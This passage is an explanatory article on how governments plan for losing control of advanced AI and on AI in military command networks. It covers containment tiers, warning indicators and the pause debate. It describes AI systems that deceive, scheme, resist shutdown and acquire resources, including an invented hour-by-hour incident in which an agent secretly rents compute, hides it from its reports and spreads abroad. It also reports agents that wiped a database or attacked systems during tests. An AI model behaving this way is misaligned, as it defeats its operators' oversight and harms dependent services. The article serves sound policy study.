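# Government planning for loss of control over advanced AI, and the debate over AI in military command and control

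## What loss of control and command and control mean

Loss of control over AI is a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably prevent, interrupt or contain what it does. Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and networks through which military commanders understand a situation, make decisions and direct their forces. Governments have to decide what they would do if an advanced AI system acted against its operators and nobody could readily stop it, and how far to allow AI into the networks that carry military decisions, including decisions about nuclear weapons.

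Government planning for loss of control mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the agents that companies build from them. Agents use software tools to take actions over many steps instead of only answering questions. The debate over military command and control covers these systems and also much older, narrower software, so a claim about "AI in command networks" can refer to either.

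### Why definitions of loss of control differ

There is no generally accepted definition of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use. It found that writers disagree about how capable a system must be before the term applies, whether people have to lose control or only oversight, and whether they could regain control. The way other industries use the phrase is little help in defining it. In aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in defence it can mean an adversary seizing a weapon, or interference with command and control itself.

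The disagreement over whether control must be hard to regain has the largest practical effect. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guidance document under the EU's AI Act, refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is much stricter, requiring that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues apply the European wording and an earlier version of the international definition to a real case in which a coding system wiped a company's production database even though its user had told it to change nothing. The case would count under a literal reading of the Code, since the user could not reliably direct the system, but it falls outside the international definition because regaining control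 was simple.

A bill introduced by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 sets an even lower threshold. According to the summary in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that includes many ordinary software failures. The paper, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines loss of control more narrowly, as a situation in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse outcomes that nobody wanted.

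Definitions also differ in whose control is at stake. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take the operator's perspective, while Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take the developer's and ask whether the developer can still predict and steer the system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature never says what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so control depends on which person or group is meant and which level of goal. A hospital could lose control of its scheduling agent and still achieve its broader goal of treating patients. By this definition people have long been losing control of things, as Chin and colleagues accept, so it would be a poor trigger for an emergency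 plan. It is useful for explaining how control works, and that explanation fits military command fairly well.

Both debates also involve a distinction between active and passive loss of control. Loss of control is active when an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human oversight, and passive when people stop exercising oversight that they nominally still have. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 gives the usual reasons for the passive kind: the system's decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to follow, people trust them too much, or competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise. Most writing on emergency response is about the active kind, but the passive kind is the more likely concern in a military headquarters.

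### Apollo's three grades, and RAND's definition

Stix and colleagues tried to avoid the dispute over wording by looking at the scenarios that researchers describe. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They then rated each scenario by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), which produced three grades.

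Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to stop. OpenAI's agent Operator, for example, once made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The grade's upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, a threshold taken from a 2011 US government assessment of national-level risks and adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues do not count Deviation as loss of control proper.

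Bounded loss of control means major damage that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, which severely slows hospitals and ports. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this category.

The remaining four belong to Strict loss of control, which means maximal and permanent harm. All four end in human extinction.

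The grades give officials a vocabulary and separate a mistaken purchase from a national emergency. But Stix and colleagues used a single figure, estimated economic impact, to measure both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot distinguish a costly event that ends quickly from a less costly one that nobody can stop. An AI system that kept running on servers beyond its operator's reach, but had so far harmed no one, would score low on both axes, yet a government would want to know about it immediately. Stix and colleagues also excluded Deviation on the basis of only a dozen scenarios, selected partly because their economic impact could be estimated. They acknowledge that a small, contained event may be an early warning of a larger one, and that an event can escalate from one grade to the next.

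RAND, a US-based research organisation, defines loss of control by the failure of oversight rather than by the damage. Its study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which the UK government commissioned, describes the problem as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because the catastrophe need only be potential, the locked-out administrators would have a loss-of-control incident in the first hour, long before anyone could estimate the damage, whereas Apollo's grade becomes certain only once the damage is known. Operator's purchase would presumably fall outside both definitions. RAND's wording also leaves open whether control can be regained, so it covers both the Bounded and Strict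 grades. However, it gives no measure of "adequately", and Somani and colleagues concede that no clear thresholds exist for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. RAND's definition is better for raising an alarm, while Apollo's grades are more useful for deciding how large the response should be.

### The phases of contingency planning

Contingency planning means deciding before an emergency who will detect it, who may act, what they may do and how services will continue. One early step is to name the hazard. Chinese authorities did this in February 2025, when they listed AI security incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics in a national emergency plan, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Planners have largely borrowed the remaining phases from cybersecurity, where the US standards agency NIST describes a cycle of preparation,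 detection and analysis, containment with eradication and recovery, and review afterwards. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adapts this cycle to AI. For a government, the phases are, in order, prevention, detection, decision, containment and recovery.

Prevention depends mostly on what people allow a system to do. Stix and colleagues recommend that deployers ask whether the setting is high-stakes, which tools the system needs, and which permissions it can do without.

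Detection depends on indicators and warning, a method from intelligence work in which analysts agree in advance on a list of observable signs to watch for. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and attach a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research settings or controlled tests. At level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, and at level 5, corrective measures no longer work. Someone also has to verify the signs, because a false alarm could lead to a damaging shutdown.

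In the decision phase, someone with the authority to act judges whether the threshold has been crossed and orders a response. This may require an emergency shutdown power, the legal authority for a government to order a company to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system.

Containment stops the system from causing further effects by cutting its access, computing power or network connections. Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers for accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise. These are interventions installed beforehand that act automatically and reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. For a system that works against its operators, he proposes an escalating series of deliberate, authorised steps, from closer monitoring and isolation to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, power supplies. Responders must then remove the threat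 before they restore service, because lifting containment too early lets the threat resume.

Recovery therefore has to repair damage from the response as well as from the incident. Gruetzemacher points out that a loss of power could affect people on life-support equipment. He argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know society can withstand it, so spare food, medicine and power capacity are part of the plan.

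### The command-and-control cycle

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, intervening, and sensing again. Military command follows the same loop but involves more people.

The cycle begins with sensor data from satellites, radars, drones and intercepted signals. Analysts turn the data into an assessment, for example that an object has left the ground at a certain place and is heading in a certain direction. Staff officers then draw up courses of action, which are the options they present to the commander. The commander picks one, alters it or waits. The network carries the order to the units that will execute it, and their reports and new sensor data show what the order achieved. The cycle then repeats, sometimes within minutes.

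Software is most common in the early stages of this cycle. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes missile-warning programs that follow fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate. At NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, a system called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Those data were previously held in separate systems, and no one could see them all together. Ukraine's Delta platform combines drone footage, signals and maps into a picture that units share.

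Further along the cycle, Israel's Gospel system processes battlefield data into tactical recommendations, which is already close to proposing options. In 2025, Mishra and Reiner expected that military systems would generate and compare several courses of action in seconds within four or five years. They listed reasons it might take longer, including scarce military training data and the difficulty of building systems that an enemy can't easily fool.

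In most of these arrangements, a person still makes the decision. But the commander chooses among options based on the assessment, which depends on what the fusion software kept or discarded, so an early error can indirectly shape the decision.

### What nuclear command adds

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the part of command and control that warns of nuclear attack, supports the leader's decision and carries nuclear orders. In the United States it comprises roughly 204 systems, according to a *Q&A* (2025) with Sylvia Mishra, director of nuclear policy at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. These systems connect the president to land-based missiles, submarines and bombers at all times. They must deliver an authorised order under any conditions and prevent an unauthorised one.

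Mishra identifies three subsystems where adding more AI is both most likely and most risky. Strategic warning detects launches and unusual military activity. Decision support combines the warnings with other information and presents it to leaders. Adaptive targeting updates and reorders targets as intelligence changes. The most obvious danger is that leaders could mistake a false pattern in the warning subsystem for an attack and respond with nuclear weapons.

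Automation in this field is decades old. Mishra and Reiner explain that planners have historically preferred software with transparent and verifiable reasoning, often deterministic software, in which the same input always produces the same output. Frontier models fit that preference poorly because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, their developers cannot fully predict what behaviours training will produce. The current dispute is therefore over how much AI to add, of which kind, and at which point in the cycle.

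### Decision support, delegated action and the human's place

Decision support software informs or recommends a decision but does not carry it out. Under delegated action, the system carries out the decision. Human oversight of a system that can act commonly takes one of two forms. A human in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene.

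An air-defence battery with its operator in the loop holds fire until the operator approves each shot. With the operator on the loop, the battery fires at incoming objects unless the operator calls it off. If the operator freezes or the communications link fails, the first battery does nothing and the second keeps shooting. Doing nothing may be the worse outcome if the missiles are real, which is why some officers want the faster, on-the-loop arrangement for defence.

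US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, pledged in 2025 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond launch to warning and assessment. The pledge does not specify how much checking the human must do, so a duty officer who confirms a combined picture from several sources after only a glance would still count as being in the loop.

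Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Labelling data is very different from working in a warning centre, so the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect would be among trained officers. But it illustrates how decision support could lead to passive loss of control even with every approval step still in place.

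### Where the two questions meet

Suppose a data-fusion program in a warning network begins to report objects that are not there, and its operators cannot correct it. Under an emergency plan, they would disconnect it. But the officers managing the emergency rely on the same program to tell whether an attack is under way. Without it, they would have to go back to separate feeds that few of them may have practised reading together. If they leave it running, they have to act on a picture they have reason to distrust. Gruetzemacher's stronger containment measures would make the problem worse, since military communications may depend on the same networks and power supplies that responders would shut down.

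The failed system can thus be the one responders need. In terms of Chin and colleagues' levels of control, a commander can lose control of one tool and keep control of the forces, provided there is another way to see what is happening and another way to send orders. Stix and colleagues class military use as a high-stakes setting and ask deployers to check, before they deploy, whether a failure would spread to connected systems. In a command network, that check has to include the emergency plan itself and whether anyone could carry it out with the AI system switched off.

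## The case for preparing an emergency response

Governments plan for pandemics and major cyberattacks without knowing when the next one will come or what it will look like. Advocates of similar plans for loss of control over AI say the same reasoning applies. They need to show that an incident is plausible, though not necessarily likely, that it would move quickly, and that officials can make some decisions far more easily before an incident than during one.

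Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, made an early version of this argument for the United States, borrowing from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. They asked the government to prepare for plausible threats without waiting for certainty. Scientists may not agree about the danger until an emergency is very close, so a government that waits for agreement would lose its time to prepare. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that even a five percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. The five percent is not an estimate of the risk, and the argument would still hold at a much lower figure, at least for the cheap parts of a plan, such as contact lists, thresholds and drills. Spare power stations are harder to justify on a small probability.

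### Time, authority and knowledge

Delay can make a response impossible. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Some incidents could also unfold faster than people can make decisions, which is why Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers. How fast real systems act and how fast people notice are separate empirical questions.

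Authority would be unclear because a single runaway agent could affect its developer, several cloud companies, a hospital network and servers abroad at once. Wasil and colleagues expected such risks to involve several departments and wanted the government to decide in advance which agency would do what. A government with emergency shutdown powers would still lose hours if nobody knew who was authorized to use them.

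AI companies hold the key knowledge for detecting a loss of control. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on developers' own tests before release and their own monitoring afterwards, with little outside checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Even developers have limited knowledge of what happens with open-source models, since other people can modify and run them with little oversight.

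Wasil and colleagues illustrated the knowledge problem with a fictional company that lets a new AI system take over much of its research because it fears a less careful competitor will do so first. The company's evaluators suspect the system could deceive them but can't tell whether it is. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

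A staffed hotline, one of the ten recommendations, would solve part of that problem. Others called for the government to interview employees at frontier companies regularly, and for auditors to work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. An emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. The government would also write formal plans, set triggers for activating them, and rehearse them in regular drills. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues noted, the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI-related risk.

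### RAND's findings and recommendations

A year later, in July 2025, Somani and colleagues described many of the same gaps. Experts had not agreed on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, how safeguards would interact with those capabilities, or which warning signs were best. Companies' safety frameworks differed in how they escalated risks. Ordinary cybersecurity tools such as firewalls and malware detection were essential but might not be enough, and better containment would require advances in technical AI safety.

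For detection, Somani and colleagues recommend that governments, developers and others first agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it. A company can't reliably report something that it and the government define differently. They also recommend that developers and researchers standardise their tests and make them more reliable, and that governments improve the flow of information between everyone involved. Governments should also track computing resources, they say, which might reveal an AI system running where nobody expected one.

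Under the recommendations on escalation, developers should write clear protocols and exercise them regularly. Governments should consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and incidents. They should also set up disclosure channels for developers' employees and protect those who use them. Developers, government departments and national AI safety institutes should coordinate across sectors and borders.

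Developers should prepare fast, flexible containment measures and support research into new ones. They should also build safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. Governments should help protect model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model outside the developer's control. Governments and developers should also strengthen safety culture and design systems to be secure from the start.

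This division of labour is useful, but it leaves much of the early response to developers, who may have commercial reasons to wait before calling something an emergency. Mandatory reporting would reduce that problem, but the recommendation is only that governments consider it.

### What a plan contains

A plan starts with a list of warning signs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list deception, the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and five others. Scheming means covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to follow instructions. Manipulation means exploiting vulnerable users or the system's own operators. Self-preserving behaviour includes avoiding shutdown or correction. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system that did well in training competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Drift is a gradual loss of good behaviour over successive periods of use.

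They distinguish an indicator, which is a sign to look for, from an indication, which is documented evidence that it has occurred. By their account, all seven indicators have already occurred somewhere in experiments, academic research or real use. A single sighting therefore can't be the alarm, and the decision to raise one has to depend mostly on the warning levels. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Features of level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

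The events of summer 2026 would be hard to classify on this scale. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes several incidents in which frontier models crossed the boundaries set for them and acted against real systems, including during the companies' own cybersecurity evaluations. An incident during an evaluation seems to belong at level 1, which covers research and tests, but if it deceives or harms people outside the test, it also seems to fit level 4. A government that adopts the scale would have to decide whether to classify such incidents by their setting or their effect. Effect seems the better choice, since the owner of a damaged system is no better off because the damage began in a test.

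The plan also has to cover detection and reporting, including what a company must report, to whom, how soon, and which records it must keep. The threshold for reporting should be much lower than the threshold for intervening, because a report does not commit anyone to a shutdown. Someone in government needs enough access and skill to check each report.

The severity level determines who decides and what they may do. Stix and colleagues distinguish damage that people can still contain from permanent catastrophe, but officials need finer distinctions in the first hours of an incident. Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of response, with different measures for accidents and for systems that work against their operators.

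| Class | System working against its operators | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, use of other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, closed environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, coordinated international response | Emergency shutdown by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency limits on computing |
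| 2 | Shutting down power and production, with catastrophic side effects accepted to prevent an existential outcome | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

The measures target what an advanced AI system needs to operate at global scale, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centres, networks, robots, production and power. He thinks governments could install the automatic measures now with fairly little political difficulty. The deliberate ones need authorisation at the national security level. A company could presumably take most Class 0 steps itself, while Class 1 would need a regulator or minister and Class 2 a head of government.

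However, responders may not know in the first hours which column describes the incident. An agent that keeps repeating a faulty task can look much like one that resists correction. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, so a working plan would need to add a rule for acting under this uncertainty. A sensible rule would be to start with the measures that are easiest to undo.

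To keep services running, planners need to list in advance who depends on the systems that responders may switch off, and how each would manage without them. Recovery is slow if the AI system was working against its operators, because responders have to search other devices for dormant copies. Gruetzemacher would judge recovery by its speed, whether government kept functioning, and whether society kept its future options open.

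### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Gruetzemacher notes that if an AI system is running in several countries at once, responders must either coordinate with other governments or violate their sovereignty. To prepare for such cases, Wasil and colleagues recommended track II dialogues (informal talks outside official diplomacy), agreed red lines on AI capabilities and uses, and a way for governments to send each other urgent warnings.

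Governments could draft part of the warning in advance, leaving blanks for the system involved, what it is doing, which services the sender is about to shut down and what help the sender needs. The draft could also state that no government is directing the system. This matters because a country under attack from servers abroad will probably suspect a foreign state first, and could mistake a sudden network shutdown for preparation for war. But a real attacker could send the same message as cover, so the draft is much more useful if the two sides have already agreed what evidence should accompany it.

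The same approach works domestically. Cloud companies could agree by contract to suspend accounts when a named official makes a verified request, and government lawyers could draft emergency orders, leaving only the facts to be filled in.

### Why food and medicine belong in the plan

The reserves of food, medicine and power in Gruetzemacher's plan are meant to make leaders readier to order a shutdown. Cutting power or networks is certain to cause harm, while the harm from the AI system is uncertain, so a leader without reserves may hesitate until it is too late. Reserves therefore lower the risk from AI without changing the AI itself.

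Suppose a shutdown would kill C people and has a probability q of stopping an AI system that would otherwise kill H people. A leader who only wants to minimise expected deaths should order the shutdown when the probability that the threat is real exceeds C/(qH). To use invented figures, if the shutdown would kill 10,000 people, the AI system would kill one million, and the shutdown works half the time, the leader should act once the threat is more than 2 percent likely. If reserves cut deaths from the shutdown to 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.2 percent.

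By the same calculation, however, a leader who acts on weaker evidence will order more shutdowns by mistake, although each mistake will do less damage. Leaders may also hesitate because they doubt the evidence or fear blame, and stocks of medicine won't change that. Still, many of these reserves would also be useful in an ordinary blackout or epidemic.

Gruetzemacher also proposes a second kind of resilience, for scenarios in which regaining control would otherwise be impossible. It would rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a very capable system can't get around. His examples include manual shut-off controls for energy infrastructure, and hardware that prevents autonomous machines from acting without cryptographic authorisation. He considers both kinds of resilience more politically feasible than slowing AI development. He also expects them to deter an AI system from attempting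 a takeover by making success less certain. This is the most speculative part of his case, because it assumes that the system would weigh its chances of success.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

The following incident is invented, as are its timings. It takes place in a country that has adopted a plan of this kind.

At two in the morning, staff at an AI company notice that one of its agents, which maintains cloud servers for several hospitals and a port, is renting computing power that nobody approved. The rentals don't appear in the agent's activity reports. The staff cancel the agent's access, but the activity continues through accounts with a second cloud provider in another country.

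One hour in, the shift supervisor calls the government hotline. The plan requires a call when two indicators appear together and the activity has spread beyond the company's systems, so the supervisor doesn't need a manager's permission. Without that rule, the response would stall while the supervisor woke a manager, the manager woke a lawyer, and they discussed whether this was just a bug. During that time, nobody outside the company would know that a decision was needed.

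By the third hour, an inspector who already works at the company has read the logs and confirmed to the government's emergency unit that the company can't stop the activity. In a country with no inspector and no agreement on access, officials would have to rely on what the company told them. The company might refuse to hand over customer records without a formal legal request.

In the fourth hour, hospital booking systems slow down and the port's gates stop opening. Nobody can tell whether the agent is working against its operators. The emergency unit starts with Class 0 and isolates the affected servers, which doesn't help. It then moves to Class 1, and the decision passes to a minister named in the plan, with a deputy on call. If nobody had been assigned the decision, the cybersecurity agency, the health ministry and the police would each see part of the problem and might wait for one another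 to lead.

In the sixth hour, the minister asks what would happen if the first provider shut down its regional network. Officials have a list of the services that depend on it, and they give hospitals an hour's notice to switch to paper records and local copies of medication charts. Without the list, the minister would have to order a shutdown without knowing which services it would disrupt, or wait while officials telephoned hospitals.

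Shutting down the network at home would achieve little while the foreign accounts stay open. In the seventh hour, the government sends its prepared message to officials abroad, who have been watching what looks like an intrusion from the sender's country. They recognise the format, check the attached evidence and contact the second provider. Without an agreed channel, the request would have gone through an embassy to people who might already suspect an attack.

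Both providers cut off the agent in the ninth hour, and the activity stops. The hospitals want their systems back immediately, but under the plan, a designated official must first certify that no copies remain. That takes until the following evening, and then services return in a set order, with hospitals first. Without that official, responders could give in to pressure from the hospitals and reconnect too early.

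Most of these stalls involve a missing rule, list or contact, which a government could supply without new technology. In the example, the cut-off works once someone orders it, but rules, lists and contacts can't guarantee that.

### What US security officials expect

People who have worked in the US government think much of this preparation is missing there. The Institute for Security and Technology had already run two tabletop exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident, which, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, revealed a real gap in understanding of the consequences. The Institute then surveyed national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute. The sponsor has a position on the subject, and its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad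 scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

The Institute sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys, each with more than 70 questions. Eighty-seven percent of respondents were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries and retired generals.

Respondents put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at a median of 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. When the Institute asked whether operators could detect an agent that exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48 percent said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26 percent thought it difficult or impossible. Respondents most often named speed of response as a gap in defences against AI threats (59 percent), followed by legal and regulatory frameworks (48 percent).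 In written answers, they said they had no framework or process for turning a warning sign into a decision.

In the survey's most publicised result, a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). That majority was 61 percent of the 56 people who gave concrete answers about both the risk and their limit, or about 34 of the 111 respondents, and it includes those whose estimate fell in the same range as their limit. Only 45 percent of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than their limit.

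The sample can't show what US officials in general believe. The Institute recruited through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in AI risk are probably over-represented. Of the respondents, 85 percent worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. Sixteen respondents answered in interviews, which may have encouraged more socially acceptable responses. But the survey closed before OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of that summer's incidents, so alarm at those disclosures can't explain the results.

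The answers about institutions deserve more trust than the forecasts. Someone with ten years in government is well placed to know whether a procedure exists for acting on a warning, but may have no special insight into what AI will do by 2036. The forecasts are also ambiguous, because "outside human control" could mean anything from a minor lapse to a disaster. However, the evidence about procedures comes from optional written answers.

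In September 2026, Sanger and Volz reported in the New York Times article *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that there had been almost no substantive response to the summer's warnings. President Trump told a reporter that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction but was worried about losing the AI race. A plan that requires the president to authorise the most drastic measures depends on the president taking the threat seriously.

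### The companies' own exercises

AI companies are also preparing, but apparently for a different problem. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that would cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. Many industry insiders told her they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

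The exercises she describes concern the public and political revolt that would follow, and the work focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. It is unclear whether either company rehearses calling the government in the first hour or shutting down its own systems. Such rehearsals would be closer to the training that Somani and colleagues recommended.

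Curi also reports that the executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but want to shape the laws and policies that US leaders will turn to after a first catastrophe. If officials have drafted nothing themselves by then, the companies' proposals may be the only ones ready.

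## The case against relying on emergency plans

An emergency plan takes effect only after something has gone wrong. Some critics think that is too late, while others doubt that the emergency will ever happen or think the real danger lies elsewhere. These objections could show that a plan would be useless or harmful, or only that a government would be unwise to rely on a plan alone.

### Prevention before response

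Planners such as Somani and colleagues accept that containment may come too late. A sufficiently capable system might gain control over resources before anyone raised the alarm, and hotlines and shutdown orders would then be of little use. Advocates of prevention conclude from this that governments should slow or stop development before anyone builds such a system.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a version of this argument and gives a timeline (Amodei, 2026). He points to an incident in July 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked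 computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also worries that companies' increasing use of AI to build the next generation of AI could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The estimate of six to twelve months is Amodei's personal judgement. But if he is right about the botnet, closing one company's accounts wouldn't affect the hijacked machines, and responders would have to consider the network and power shutdowns in Gruetzemacher's higher classes.

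### Halting development or slowing it

People who favour prevention disagree about how much is needed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a halt, and on 3 September 2026 they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

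The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, a system counts as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

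"Match" is a low bar for superintelligence, and the summary doesn't specify which humans or how many tasks. Some people would say that current models already qualify. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, instead describes a ban on systems that surpass human intelligence and on systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Under the summary, a model with those abilities would not be banned for having them, but its developer would have to remove them under the new agency's supervision.

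Sanders argues that society shouldn't let company leaders make AI more powerful when they admit they don't fully understand it. The announcement also cites earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work if their safeguards fell behind, and claims that none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour those promises. That is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which paused training of its most capable model for just over two weeks before releasing it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

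Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting model training. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make models safer. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

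In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation instead. One proposal would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that this would provide far too little time. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the 60-to-90-day period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own voluntary experiment, a 14-day wait, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up. These figures are medians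 from wide distributions and depend on the group's assumptions about how fast AI speeds up its own development. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, and the number later passed 1,300. They wanted Washington to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools were for slowing development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories were therefore asking for a kind of contingency plan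 rather than a slowdown, although theirs would apply to the whole industry and take effect before an incident.

### If rivals carry on

The White House's main answer to all these proposals is that other countries would continue developing AI. In October 2026, Scott Kupor told CNBC that "there is no magical kill switch", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Kupor is vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced that month. He meant that slowing down at home wouldn't stop adversaries from advancing. That is a separate issue from the power to shut down a single system, which the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create.

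Kupor's argument is strong against one country halting alone. Amodei accepts much of it, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to pair any slowdown with restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. That pairing invites suspicion in China. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the technology writer Alberto, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

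Advocates of a coordinated slowdown don't expect the United States to stop alone. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development, though as slowly as possible without falling behind. It is unclear whether each side could check that the other had slowed down. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI risk company Gladstone AI, tells the podcast host Shapira that nobody yet has the technology to verify this confidently.

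But if Kupor is right that rivals will carry on, the United States needs an emergency plan even more. A system could escape control in a country where American safety law does not apply, then cause damage in American hospitals and ports.

### What planners say to the prevention camp

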